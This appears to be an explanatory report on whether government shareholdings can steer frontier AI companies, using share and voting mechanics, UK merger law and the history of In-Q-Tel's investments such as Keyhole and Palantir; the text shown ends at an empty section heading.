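# Government shareholdings as a way to steer frontier AI companies

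## What is a government stake in a company, and what would steering mean?

A government has a stake in a company when it owns some of the company's shares. It can buy the shares, accept them in return for a grant or a permission, or require the company by law to hand them over. If the government holds most of the votes, it can run the company. Otherwise, its power to change what the company does depends on the rights its shares carry, any contracts signed alongside them, and how much the company needs the money. Politicians have begun to discuss stakes in frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

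In the United States, federal shareholding has grown quickly since January 2025. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had counted 40 companies by late October 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which also counts deals by the government's development bank, had 43. Both totals include announced but uncompleted deals, and no agency publishes an official list. *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) put the 37 deals that CFR had recorded by the end of July at $27.6 billion. Many of the companies mine critical minerals or make chips. President Trump has reportedly also talked to the industry about stakes in AI companies, though no details were public by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI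 Firms* (2026).

Earlier US stakes mostly came out of rescues, though the federal government also held minority shares in the country's first two national banks and bought the Panama Railroad Company in 1903 as part of the plan for the canal. It also put capital and land into the transcontinental railways in the nineteenth century, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. But the large holdings date from crises. Harrell (2025) writes in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* that by the mid-1930s a federal lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, owned stakes in about half the nation's banks. Congress set up Amtrak in 1970 because most passenger railways faced bankruptcy. In 2008 and 2009 the government took shares in banks and in General Motors under a programme that Congress had authorised and given an end date, and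 it later sold them. The stakes taken since 2025 differ from these. Intel, the chipmaker in which the government took 9.9%, was not in immediate danger of failing, and CSIS describes the new stakes as proactive investments meant to reduce dependence on China. Their legal footing is also looser, because Harrell found that the government relies mainly on broad wording in statutes that neither authorise nor forbid it to take shares. Officials do not present the new stakes as temporary either. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called them "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a state-owned fund that invests in shares and other assets.

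### Shares, votes and directors

Larkspur, an invented company, has 800 shares. Its two founders own 520, and staff and early backers own the other 280. Larkspur then creates 200 new shares, and a government buys them at $10,000 each, for a total of $2 million. The government now owns 200 of the 1,000 shares, a 20% stake. It has a claim to a fifth of any profit that Larkspur pays out, and to a fifth of what is left for shareholders if the company closes. Because the shares are new, the $2 million goes to Larkspur. If the government had bought 200 shares from the founders instead, the founders would have received the money.

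Suppose Larkspur is a Delaware corporation, as OpenAI and Anthropic are. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 212 Voting rights of stockholders* (2019), each share carries one vote unless the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. Under the Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board, not the shareholders, manages the company or oversees its management, and the holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove any director. The founders, with 520 votes, therefore decide who sits on Larkspur's board, and the government's 200 votes do not entitle it to a fifth of the seats.

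A charter can change these rules, so the percentage a government owns is not enough to judge its power. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock* allows a company to issue classes of shares with full votes, limited votes or none. If the government's 200 shares are non-voting, it keeps its claim on profits, and the founders' share of the votes rises from 52% to 65%. A charter can also give the holders of one class the right to elect their own director. On those terms, a government with 20% of Larkspur, or with 1%, could hold one of five board seats. It might instead accept only a board observer, who may attend meetings and see the papers but may not vote.

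Governments also use instruments other than ordinary shares, such as warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Suppose the government gets a five-year warrant for 100 more Larkspur shares at $10,000 each. If the price rises to $50,000, it can pay $1 million for shares worth $5 million, and its holding rises to 300 of 1,100 shares, or about 27%. If the price falls, it lets the warrant lapse. It gets no votes from those shares until it buys them, so the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* does not count an unexercised warrant as ownership. Conditions can make a warrant an incentive. CFR's *How the Government Invests* notes that part of the US warrant in Trilogy Metals, a mining company, depends on the construction of a road that would ease access to the company's Alaskan mines.

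A golden share lets its holder veto listed decisions, however small the stake. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025. The veto reportedly covers moving the company's legal home abroad, cutting planned investment and relocating jobs, and the share carries no ordinary claim on profits. With a golden share in Larkspur, the government could stop a sale to a foreign buyer. It could not make the company write code, except by refusing to approve a sale until the founders agreed to do so.

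A side agreement, by contrast, can require the company to act. It is a contract, signed alongside the investment, that gives the investor rights its shares do not carry. For a further $300,000, Larkspur might promise to build a version of its software that works offline. That promise would bind Larkspur whether the investor owned 20% of it or 1%. In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, pairs its investments with agreements like this.

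### Control, material influence and passive ownership

Control is the power to decide a company's policy, and Larkspur's founders have it. Material influence is the power to affect policy but not decide it. The term comes from UK merger law, which can treat a purchase that confers material influence as a merger, allowing the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to review it. In the CMA's *Mergers guidance*, "policy" covers a company's commercial conduct: its strategic direction, budget, business plans, major investments and choice of senior managers. An investor can have material influence without having used it.

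The CMA looks first at votes. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes in a UK company can generally block special resolutions, which major decisions often require, and the CMA is likely to treat that as material influence even if one other person owns all the remaining shares. Below 25%, it looks for other evidence of influence, such as low turnout. If Larkspur were British, the government's 200 votes could not block a special resolution if every vote were cast. But if fewer than 80 of the 280 votes held by staff and early backers were cast, the government would have more than a quarter of the votes cast and could block the resolution. Willkie's *The revolution will be consulted upon beforehand* (2025) records that the authorities have found material influence at 17.9%, when British Sky Broadcasting bought into the television company ITV, and at about 16%, when Amazon bought into Deliveroo.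 Findings below 15% are rare.

The CMA can also find material influence where a party has no votes. It considers board seats, though a single director or observer is unlikely to be enough without other factors, and how much the company depends on the other party. A lender that can threaten to withdraw its loan may have material influence, and so may the sole supplier of something the company cannot do without. In 2025 the CMA concluded that the evidence was consistent with Microsoft having a high degree of influence over OpenAI, even though Microsoft had no voting rights in it. Businesses have complained about such open-ended judgments, and the UK government consulted until March 2026 on tightening the test and writing it into legislation.

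Passive ownership is a claim on profits with only the ordinary protections of a minority shareholder, such as access to certain information or rights in a liquidation. Most of the stakes Washington has announced look closer to this than to material influence. When the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with four companies in October 2026, it said it would take "a minority, non-controlling, non-voting equity stake". Still, the CMA counts it as a sign of influence if a company becomes less willing to pursue certain strategies because they would bring it into conflict with an investor. A company might well hesitate to oppose a government that owns a tenth of it, but if that government is also its regulator and a large customer, it might hesitate even without the shareholding.

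### Six channels of influence

A part-owner can influence a company through votes, board seats, side agreements, information, money, and the signal its presence sends to customers and lenders.

A minority owner can use its votes mainly to block decisions, and those votes count for more when no one else has a large holding. At Larkspur, the founders can outvote everyone else. A board seat gives influence earlier, because a director hears about plans while they can still be changed and can argue with the people making them. One director out of five can often do no more than argue, and under Delaware law directors owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders as a whole, regardless of who chose them. Side agreements are firmer because a court can enforce them, but they cover only what the parties thought to write down.

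The government can use information to see whether Larkspur is keeping its promises, and what is coming, in time to place an order or draft a rule. Information doesn't change anything at the company by itself.

How much influence the government gains by funding a company depends on what other funding the company could get. If Larkspur has three months of cash left, the government can ask for a lot before it pays the $2 million. Once it has paid, its leverage is the next payment. The CMA made a related point about AI developers, which need so much capital that an investor with no formal rights may still sway them through regular contact with senior managers. That presumably holds only while other investors are scarce. One attraction of selling shares is that Larkspur never has to repay the money, and Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* argues for this reason that public equity can be patient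 capital in a way that a loan cannot.

The signal that a government stake sends to investors and customers is the hardest channel to measure. CSIS argues that a federal stake marks a company as a strategic asset and so draws in private investors, citing the more than $450 billion of private money that has gone into US chipmaking since the CHIPS Act of 2022. But that act paid out grants, and much of the money was committed before the government owned any chipmaker's shares. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had received venture capital from both government and private funds, which found that the government money came first in 71% of cases. This is consistent with a signal, but the sample leaves out every firm that took government money and never attracted a private investor. A government stake may also put off foreign customers if they are wary of software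 from a company that another state partly owns.

### The counterfactual test

Steering means causing a company to do something of public value that it would not otherwise have done, or not as soon. Suppose Larkspur ships its offline version a year after the investment and an army starts using it. Whether the government steered Larkspur depends on what would have happened without the investment. If a mining company had already ordered the same product, the government changed nothing. If Larkspur had already planned to ship the offline version three years after the investment date, the government brought it forward by two years. If Larkspur had no plans for it and no commercial customer wanted it, the product exists because of the government.

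An argument for shareholding also has to pass a harder test, which is a comparison with a government that acts but buys no shares. Larkspur might have built the offline version for a $300,000 order alone. In that case the government did steer the company, but it did so through the order, and the $2 million of shares added nothing.

Success stories as told rarely pass either test, because investors choose companies already heading where they want them to go. Better evidence would be a product plan dated before the deal, a similar company that the government passed over, or an action that plainly cost the company money. Outsiders often cannot get this evidence. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) found that no public securities filings exist for stakes in privately held companies. Taking a stake can also reduce the government's influence over a company.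 Grants usually carry conditions, and by Harrell's account the Intel deal released the company from much of what it had promised in return for its grants.

The definition of steering also requires public value, so a government that pressed Larkspur to hire a minister's friends would change the company's conduct without steering it. CSIS lists such cronyism, and the politicisation of company decisions more generally, among the main risks of public stakes.

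### Six public needs

What might a government want from a frontier AI company that the company would not supply unprompted? Six needs cover most of the ground.

| Public need | What the company would have to do | Why it might not do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions suited to government work | Adapt a model to run on classified networks, cut off from the internet | The same engineers may earn more on products for the mass market |
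| Protection of model weights from theft | Build defences that could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model | The company bears only part of the harm a theft would do |
| Access for outside testers before release | Let government or independent experts examine a model before customers get it | Testing can delay a launch and expose faults |
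| Safety measures that cost the company money or time | Postpone a release, withhold a capability or give computing power to safety work | A rival that does none of this gains ground |
| Products for needs with little profit in them | Make, for example, tools for rare diseases or cyber-defences for small water utilities | Staff and chips earn more elsewhere |
| A public share of the gains | Pass part of its profits, or of the rise in its value, to the public | Its existing owners would have less |

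Companies have their own reasons to do some of what governments want. Governments pay for adapted models, and a developer whose weights leak has lost control of its main product. In these cases, a stake would count as steering only if it led the company to do more than it would already do to win sales and protect itself, or to do it sooner. Costly safety measures are a clearer test because commercial pressure discourages them, although regulation, reputation and the views of its own staff can all lead a company with no government shareholder to adopt them.

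A public share of the gains is a different kind of aim, because non-voting shares can provide it without changing how the company behaves. How much the public gains depends on the price the government pays for the shares. A government that pays the full market price swaps cash for shares of equal value, so it comes out ahead only if the shares earn more than the cash would have earned elsewhere.

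## How does In-Q-Tel influence the companies it invests in?

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as a non-profit investment firm, and US intelligence and defence agencies pay it to find useful commercial technology. It buys small stakes in start-ups and pays many of them to adapt their products for the agencies. Most of its influence comes from those payments and from introducing the companies to officials who might become customers. Its shares entitle it to information about a company and part of any profit, but give it little power over what the company makes.

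### Why the CIA wanted an outside investor

During the Cold War the CIA often got new technology by commissioning it, as it did with the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites. By the 1990s the lead in computing had passed to companies that sold to ordinary customers, and the agency could not match their speed or the pay they offered engineers. *In-Q-Tel* (Yannuzzi, 2000), written by a member of the CIA team that started the firm, says the agency felt it was being left behind, while many people in Silicon Valley knew little about what it needed. Smaller companies also often refused government work because of the cost of complying with federal purchasing rules.

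Ruth David, who ran the CIA's science and technology directorate, proposed a new kind of partnership with the private sector. In 1998 a small team spent four months testing the idea on venture capitalists, executives and members of Congress, many of whom criticised and changed it. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, then agreed to found In-Q-Tel. The company was legally formed in February 1999, received its first CIA contract in March, and had about $28 million to spend in its first year. Its first chief executive, Gilman Louie, came from the video games industry. One of the founders told the journalist Erik German that the "Q" refers to the gadget-maker in the James Bond films. German (2025), in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, also describes opposition from procurement officials who wanted to stop the plan and from established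 contractors who felt threatened by it.

In-Q-Tel is legally a charity with its own board of trustees. Its tax filing for the year to March 2025, reproduced on the data site Civic Intelligence as *In Q Tel Inc*, describes it as neither part of the CIA nor a government agency, but bound to the CIA by a charter agreement and annual contracts. Because a non-profit has no shareholders, the CIA cannot vote out In-Q-Tel's management, but it can decline to renew the contract. Under the terms Yannuzzi describes, In-Q-Tel does not need the CIA's approval for its deals, and the CIA judges it by the technology it delivers.

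In-Q-Tel, not the US government, owns the shares it buys in start-ups. Half of any profit goes into further investments and half into information technology projects that the CIA chooses, according to a 2014 study for the Defense Department by the research organisation RAND. In-Q-Tel is a strategic investor, meaning it wants something from a company besides a financial return. Until 2006, its employees had to put part of their pay into a fund that invested alongside it. A new chief executive abolished the fund so that staff would care more about whether agencies used the companies' products, and annual bonuses now depend partly on such use.

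### From a list of problems to a purchase

Suppose CIA analysts need translation software that works without an internet connection, and Larkspur, the invented company from the previous section, could make it. The analysts would take the problem to the In-Q-Tel Interface Center, a liaison office inside the CIA, rather than directly to Larkspur. The CIA assigned this office to write a "problem set" for In-Q-Tel, help decide whether a solution is acceptable, and protect the agency's security interests.

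The list can't contain secrets, because outsiders read it. In 2000 it covered four areas, including protecting networks against intruders, browsing the internet without being observed, and getting old and new computer systems to work together. An entry might describe a need for offline translation without naming the language analysts were struggling with or the people they were listening to. Yannuzzi explains that the CIA at first limited In-Q-Tel to unclassified work. The CIA also ruled out starting projects that the government would later classify, because In-Q-Tel would then lose credibility with its business partners. If the government classified a start-up's main product, the company could no longer sell it to other customers.

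In-Q-Tel then looks for a company. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told German that it examines about 1,000 a year, roughly half of them hardware makers, and that junior staff search the press and phone promising firms instead of waiting for business plans. It writes reports for the agencies on what it learns, including about companies it does not invest in.

In-Q-Tel requires nearly every company it considers to have, or be likely to find, customers outside government. Rubinson (2026) shows why in *IQT Public-private Partnership Mission Investing In Medical Technology*, using medicine as an example. Americans spend about $467 billion a year on retail prescription drugs, while the military health system requested $61 billion in 2025. A start-up that sold only to military doctors would struggle to raise enough capital to finish its product. If it also has civilian buyers, private investors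 pay for most of the development, and the company has a reason to keep improving the product after a government agency has bought it. The market need not be large, since In-Q-Tel will back companies that ordinary venture capitalists would reject because the likely return is too low.

The vetting can be slow. One chief executive told an Air Force researcher in 2004 that a group of PhDs had sat in his office for two or three months, asking questions no commercial customer had ever asked him. In-Q-Tel also checks the company's security and whether it is financially sound enough to complete the work the agency wants.

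If Larkspur passes, In-Q-Tel offers it a small investment, a work programme, or both. Under a work programme, which In-Q-Tel now calls a technology development agreement, it pays the company to adapt its product for the agencies. Rubinson's slides give a usual range of $250,000 to $500,000 for buying shares and a maximum of $5 million for a development agreement. Two years earlier, In-Q-Tel (2024) gave the same range for shares but a maximum of $3 million for a work programme and strategic investment together. Payments are often well below the maximum. Four of the five highest-paid outside contractors in the 2025 tax filing are companies that In-Q-Tel paid for technology development. Workera, which tests employees' skills, received $1.34 million, and the satellite maker Astranis received $1 million. The chip designer NextSilicon and pureLiFi, which transmits data by light, each received about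 $875,000.

In-Q-Tel often does not pay separately for its stake. RAND found that it typically receives warrants over shares worth 20% of the work programme. If it paid Larkspur $300,000 for the offline version, it would get warrants over $60,000 of shares, or six shares at $10,000 each. Larkspur had 800 shares before any government investment, so In-Q-Tel could end up with six of 806, or about 0.7%. If the share price rose to $50,000, In-Q-Tel could buy $300,000 of shares for $60,000, and the $240,000 gain would recover most of what it had spent on the contract.

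When In-Q-Tel does buy shares, it usually accepts the terms that private investors have already negotiated. It sends an observer to board meetings, and the observer may join the discussion. RAND reports that In-Q-Tel typically has no special voting rights and no power to force a sale of the company or make it buy back In-Q-Tel's shares.

The agency then helps to write the specification for the adaptation, but Larkspur's contract is with In-Q-Tel, so Larkspur avoids most of the federal purchasing rules. It also keeps ownership of whatever it invents. The government gets a permanent licence to use the invention for its own purposes, and Larkspur can sell the result to anyone else.

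Officials from the agency stay involved while the company works, and their technical advice can matter as much as the money. Altaeros, an In-Q-Tel company, built an uncrewed tethered balloon that carried a communications antenna. At a demonstration for In-Q-Tel and its government customer, the balloon tore apart. The customer suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the two firms that supplied the US military, and the next version worked. In-Q-Tel's chief of staff told German this story, so it is the investor's own account of its usefulness. Still, it shows that a customer can change how a company builds its product without a shareholder vote.

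In-Q-Tel's staff count two kinds of success: pilots, in which people inside an agency test the product, and adoptions, in which the agency puts it to permanent use. In-Q-Tel pays for the prototype, but the CIA has to buy any further copies out of its own budget and through its normal purchasing process. That leaves the final decision with officials who did not choose the company and may be content with the system they have.

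The time from investment to use varies widely. In-Q-Tel says the military was using Keyhole's mapping software within weeks of its investment. Bounce Imaging, which makes a throwable camera for looking into rooms before soldiers enter, received In-Q-Tel's investment in 2018 and expected to have nearly 1,000 systems in the Defense Department by the end of 2025.

### Why the payment matters more than the shares

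A start-up has few engineers, so its main choice is what they should work on. Suppose Larkspur's team has time for one project this year. A new feature for its retail customers has an expected profit of $500,000. The offline version would earn the same if an agency ordered it, but Larkspur thinks the chance of an order is only one in two. That makes the offline version's expected profit $250,000, so Larkspur will build the retail feature.

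If In-Q-Tel buys $300,000 of new shares and asks for nothing else, Larkspur has more money whichever project it picks, and the retail feature is still worth twice as much as the offline version. If In-Q-Tel instead offers the $300,000 as payment for the offline version, that project is worth $550,000 and Larkspur switches. If In-Q-Tel introduces Larkspur to the analysts and this raises the chance of an order from 50% to 90%, the offline version is worth $450,000 before any payment, and a contract for a little over $50,000 would be enough to make Larkspur switch.

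RAND built a formal model in which a government investor with a fixed budget first splits its money between general investment in a company and contracts for prototypes. The company then divides its development work between the government and private customers. RAND concluded that the investor's best split depends on how likely the product is to sell in each market. The model leaves out other benefits to the investor, such as information, and RAND did not test whether In-Q-Tel had chosen the best split.

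When In-Q-Tel wants a different product from a company, it pays for one to be developed. It also makes some investments in which it buys shares without signing a development agreement. In its tax filing, it describes these as modest deals that do not involve modifying the technology. The company continues with its own plans, and In-Q-Tel holds a stake in something that may prove useful later.

A work programme does not always change a company's plans. RAND found that some programmes pay for features that were already in the company's product plan when In-Q-Tel invested, while others give the company the means and a reason to introduce a feature sooner or to add one it had not planned. Only the second kind counts as steering. RAND does not give the proportion of each, so the number of products that agencies have adopted cannot be used to tell how often In-Q-Tel changed what a company did.

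In-Q-Tel can also offer companies access to users, which most investors cannot. A small company can rarely find out who in an intelligence agency has the problem that its product solves, let alone watch that person try it. In-Q-Tel's technical staff explain each side's needs to the other and attend the trials. This requires little from the company and may lead to a customer that would otherwise have taken years to reach.

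In-Q-Tel's board observer mainly gives it information about a company's finances, product plans and other customers, which an ordinary government buyer would seldom see. If Larkspur were about to drop the offline version, In-Q-Tel would hear about it in time to object or offer another contract, but it could not stop the directors from going ahead.

In-Q-Tel's approval also seems to attract other investors. In-Q-Tel has said that commercial venture capitalists usually invest about $40 for each dollar it invests. Paul Kwan of General Catalyst, a venture firm that has invested alongside it several times, credits In-Q-Tel's technical vetting. But the ratio does not measure how much private money In-Q-Tel attracted. In-Q-Tel looks for companies with commercial prospects and invests alongside other funds, so its share of each funding round is small. If it puts $500,000 into a $20.5 million round,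 the ratio is 40 to 1 even if every other investor had decided to invest before In-Q-Tel got involved.

### Keyhole and Google Earth

Keyhole made software that let users fly over a three-dimensional map assembled from satellite and aerial photographs. In-Q-Tel invested in the company in 2003, without announcing the sum. Keyhole was then hoping to build a tool for the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, the Pentagon's mapping service and an In-Q-Tel partner since 2001. According to In-Q-Tel, within weeks of the investment the agency was using Keyhole's technology to support US troops in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and released a new version of the software as Google Earth in 2005.

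In-Q-Tel's stake in Keyhole was evidently small. It received Google shares in exchange for its Keyhole shares, and in November 2005 it sold 5,636 of them for about $2.2 million. That would have been a good return on an investment of In-Q-Tel's usual size, but it was tiny compared with Google Earth's eventual value.

A few weeks is too short to develop much new software, so In-Q-Tel's quickest effect was to bring Keyhole a military customer with an urgent need. Keyhole already had a product, and CNN had shown it to American viewers in its coverage of the invasion of Iraq that March. The mapping agency would therefore probably have found Keyhole eventually, though perhaps not during the first months of the war. In-Q-Tel can reasonably claim to have sped up the military's use of the software.

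In-Q-Tel's claim to credit for Google Earth is weaker. Google turned Keyhole's specialist tool into a free product for the public for commercial reasons. In-Q-Tel might still have mattered if Keyhole would have failed without its money and the customer it brought, because Google would then have had no company to buy. This is possible, since start-ups of that period often ran short of cash. Even then, the intelligence agencies would have kept a useful company alive, but they would not have directed it towards making a map for the public.

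In-Q-Tel's shares played little part in this. A mapping agency that knew about Keyhole and could sign a contract quickly might have got the same software by ordering it. In 2003 In-Q-Tel was useful because it could find the company and pay it faster than the agency's purchasing office could.

### Palantir

Palantir sells software that combines records from many databases, such as phone logs, bank transfers and travel bookings, so that analysts can search them and see how people and events are connected. The investor Peter Thiel and others founded the company in 2003. According to most press accounts, In-Q-Tel invested about $2 million around 2005, while Thiel and his venture fund invested about $30 million. Over roughly three years, Palantir's engineers showed successive versions of the software to intelligence analysts in trials that In-Q-Tel helped arrange, and revised it in response to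 their feedback.

In-Q-Tel had more time to influence the product at Palantir than it had at Keyhole. Palantir's founders knew from PayPal how software could help people spot fraud, but they had not worked as intelligence analysts. They learned from the trials how analysts handled evidence and what the existing tools could not do. Outsiders cannot list the features that resulted, because the early versions and the analysts' comments on them are not public.

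Without In-Q-Tel, Palantir would probably still have existed and tried to sell to the same agencies. Its founders had that market in mind from the beginning and had about fifteen times as much private money as In-Q-Tel provided. But without the trials, they would have had to guess what analysts wanted and then persuade an agency to test the result. The software would most likely have reached the agencies later and suited them less well. If so, In-Q-Tel steered Palantir by improving and speeding up a product the company already intended to make.

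It is harder to argue that owning shares was necessary, because the CIA could have paid Palantir for a trial and given its engineers the same access to analysts. The investment may have reassured a young company that its customer was serious, and it let the public share in the company's success. Palantir was worth about $250 billion by July 2025, according to German. Its shares began trading in September 2020. In-Q-Tel recorded $202 million of programme revenue in the year to March 2021, after none the year before, according to the filings collected in ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc*. Most of that was probably gains on its start-up holdings, since the same line was negative in the year to March 2024. The filing summaries do not show how much, if any, came from Palantir.

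In-Q-Tel probably made more difference to some lesser-known companies. Peter Hadrovic's firm makes the Molar Mic, a communicator that clips over a back tooth and carries speech to the inner ear by vibration. In-Q-Tel invested in 2009, and Hadrovic told German that the device would not exist otherwise. Hadrovic has an interest in praising his backer, but few civilians need to talk by radio beside a helicopter engine, and it is hard to see which other investor would have funded the work. In-Q-Tel had more room to change what such a company made than at Palantir, which could draw on private money and expected many customers.

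### Budget and AI holdings

In-Q-Tel received $114.2 million in contributions and grants in the year to March 2025, most of it from the agencies it serves. Investment income and other receipts brought its revenue to $132.1 million. It spent $134.1 million, about half of it on pay and benefits for its 206 employees, so much of what the agencies buy is expertise. Its assets totaled $981 million, including $506 million in investments made for its mission and $362 million in publicly traded securities. According to ProPublica, annual contributions rose from $56 million in the year to March 2011 to $128 million in the year to March 2017, and have since ranged from about $93 million to $124 million.

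By 23 April 2026, In-Q-Tel had made more than 850 investments, about 15% of them in start-ups based outside the United States. Besides the CIA, its partners now include the FBI, the National Security Agency, the armed services, the intelligence services of Australia and the United Kingdom and, since 2026, the Department of Energy.

Outsiders cannot compile a complete list of In-Q-Tel's AI holdings because it does not disclose some of its investments. In 2016 it kept more than 100 of its 325 investments secret. Commercial databases list only a fraction of the total. Fundable includes several AI companies among In-Q-Tel's notable investments, including Deepgram, which makes speech recognition software, Lambda, which rents out computing power for AI, and Lila Sciences, which applies AI to laboratory research. Another database page, Raising.fi's *In-Q-Tel*, lists it as a participant in a $310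 million funding round for the AI company Odyssey in June 2026, though its share of that round may have been very small.

In-Q-Tel has invested in the Japanese AI developer Sakana AI, which names it among the new investors in a round that raised $200 million and valued the company at about $2.7 billion. Sakana AI does not say how much In-Q-Tel paid. If In-Q-Tel invested its usual amount, at most $500,000, it bought less than 0.02% of the company. Even $5 million would have bought less than 0.2%.

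The announcement does not mention a development agreement, but one would fit Sakana's plans, as the company says it is expanding from finance into defence, intelligence and manufacturing. Much of Sakana's work is combining other developers' models and adapting them to Japanese needs, and it does not try to compete by training ever larger ones. In-Q-Tel pays start-ups to do similar work for American agencies.

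## How well has the In-Q-Tel model worked, and what became of its copies?

US intelligence agencies use many products that In-Q-Tel found or paid companies to adapt, and one In-Q-Tel executive puts the adoption rate at about half. It is much less clear how many of those products the agencies would have got without In-Q-Tel. Some of the funds that imitated it are still investing, but NASA's fund barely got started. Research on government venture capital tends to favour public funds that invest alongside private ones, although some of the best evidence for public money comes from programmes that bought no shares.

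### The 2001 review

In its intelligence legislation for the 2000 fiscal year, Congress told the CIA to arrange an independent review of In-Q-Tel to determine "the success or failure of this experiment". The CIA chose Business Executives for National Security, a non-partisan group, which published its findings as *Accelerating the Acquisition and Implementation of New Technologies for Intelligence* (2001). Its panel of 30 executives, many from venture capital and investment banking, worked from January to June 2001 with help from RAND and the accountants Grant Thornton. They read In-Q-Tel's technical, legal and financial records and held more than 100 interviews with CIA leaders and ordinary users, people in Congress and the companies involved.

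The panel called In-Q-Tel's progress impressive for a two-year-old venture and recommended that it continue. In-Q-Tel had looked at more than 750 proposals and signed contracts with 23 companies. Five technologies were ready for the CIA to use or try out, and three pilots had begun. One pilot tested an electronic briefing tool that CIA staff used with the president-elect in place of large binders of cut-and-pasted pages, according to Government Executive's *CIA startup technology firm gets cautious thumbs-up* (2001). A user of another product told the panel that it did in a few minutes what his technicians had said would take them two to three days.

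Three pilots is a small sample, and the panel was not fully independent. The CIA picked the reviewer, and CIA staff reviewed the report for legal and security issues at the chairman's request. But several members said they had started out sceptical, and some worked for firms that could see In-Q-Tel as a competitor.

The panel praised In-Q-Tel, but its account of the false starts is more informative. In-Q-Tel first hired a contractor familiar with the intelligence agencies to build a secure network from existing products, but the results were disappointing. It then wrote specific requirements and asked companies to bid, a process many start-ups were uncomfortable with. Science Applications International Corporation, one of the CIA's traditional suppliers, won two of those projects. After two newspapers described In-Q-Tel as the CIA's venture capital firm in September 1999, more than 250 small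 companies sent in ideas. Some of the companies In-Q-Tel later funded told the panel they would never have considered an ordinary government contract.

In-Q-Tel's reputation as an investor therefore seems to have brought it companies that a purchasing office could not reach. This is one of the better arguments for a fund that buys shares, even if the shares give it little power afterwards. But start-ups also learned from the newspaper stories that the CIA had money to spend outside the usual rules, and a well-publicised contracting office might have attracted many of the same firms.

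By the end of March 2001, In-Q-Tel had spent $30.1 million on programmes and pilots but only $2.6 million on equity. The panel calculated that In-Q-Tel had attracted $2.15 for every dollar it put into companies and research. In-Q-Tel later claimed to have attracted $40 of private money for each dollar of its own, but the two ratios probably measure different things.

The CIA's inspector general and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers had also examined In-Q-Tel's accounts and found that it recorded its spending properly. Their audits did not establish whether the CIA got good value for that spending.

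### Do the agencies use what In-Q-Tel delivers?

The panel worried more about the CIA than about In-Q-Tel. As many as six boards had to review a new product before the agency could add it to its computer systems. Analysts learned more about In-Q-Tel from the press than from the agency. The Interface Center, the 13-person office that was supposed to connect In-Q-Tel with users, put more effort into oversight than into introductions. Other parts of the CIA saw In-Q-Tel's budget as a burden. The panel concluded that In-Q-Tel's success would depend on a process it did not control.

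Congress, the CIA and In-Q-Tel also judged success differently. In-Q-Tel had drawn up two sets of performance measures in two years, but neither still fit the way it worked. The panel wanted one set that everyone accepted, covering how quickly technology reached the CIA, whether it came into regular use, and how close In-Q-Tel was to covering its own costs.

In-Q-Tel's vice president of technology, Jenny Irvine, told an aerospace conference in January 2026 that the organization had a pilot rate of about 70% and an adoption rate of about 50%. Aerospace America's *Not-for-Profit Serves as Strategic Investor to Bridge Government Capability Gaps*, which reports the talk, does not explain how either rate was calculated. In-Q-Tel makes around 80 investments a year. If both rates apply to all of them, agencies test products from about 56 of each year's companies and adopt products from about 40.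 If the 50% applies only to products that reached a pilot, agencies adopt products from about 28.

Adoption can also mean anything from daily use by every analyst to use on two laptops in a single office. German estimated that In-Q-Tel had invested at least $1.8 billion by 2025. Spread over roughly 800 companies, that is about $2.25 million each, or $4.5 million for each company whose product an agency adopted, if half of them had a product adopted. That would be cheap for a product every analyst uses daily, but very expensive for one used only in a single office.

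Adoption rates don't measure In-Q-Tel's value as an early warning of new technologies. A former CIA director of science and technology told In-Q-Tel's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, that he valued it for "no surprises", because when someone mentioned a new technology that could affect the agency, In-Q-Tel had usually briefed him about it months before.

Companies evidently still find it difficult to turn a successful pilot into a sale. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the *ENABLE IC Acquisitions Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. It would have created a fund of up to $75 million to help companies move products from development into production. The fund could have given grants or bought products or shares, but only if a senior intelligence official attested that an agency would use the product. The bill would also have let agencies buy a product without holding a competition if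 the company had completed an In-Q-Tel work programme and the product had been shown to meet a need.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, adopted both ideas, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), but neither reached the final law. The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) kept two of the senators' other proposals: a non-binding section that encourages the agencies to work more with private capital, and a section that widens their authority to exchange staff with private companies. The Senate's bill for the following year proposed the fund again, according to the text on congress.wiki, but the proposal again failed to become law. However, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has a section on improving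 how the intelligence agencies measure their adoption of technology, which is close to what the panel had asked for 24 years earlier.

Government buyers that take no shares also struggle with adoption. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which does not invest in companies, pays them for prototypes under flexible contracts, often within months. Its director at the time, Doug Beck, spoke alongside Bowsher in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*. He counted between 60 and 100 projects that had reached military users in a meaningful way, and called this "not even close to good enough". Some companies laid off staff while their technology was proving effective in Ukraine, because their orders were too small. In-Q-Tel's shareholdings therefore do not cause the adoption problem, but a small shareholding does little to win such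 a company the large order it needs.

### Trustees, secrecy and pay

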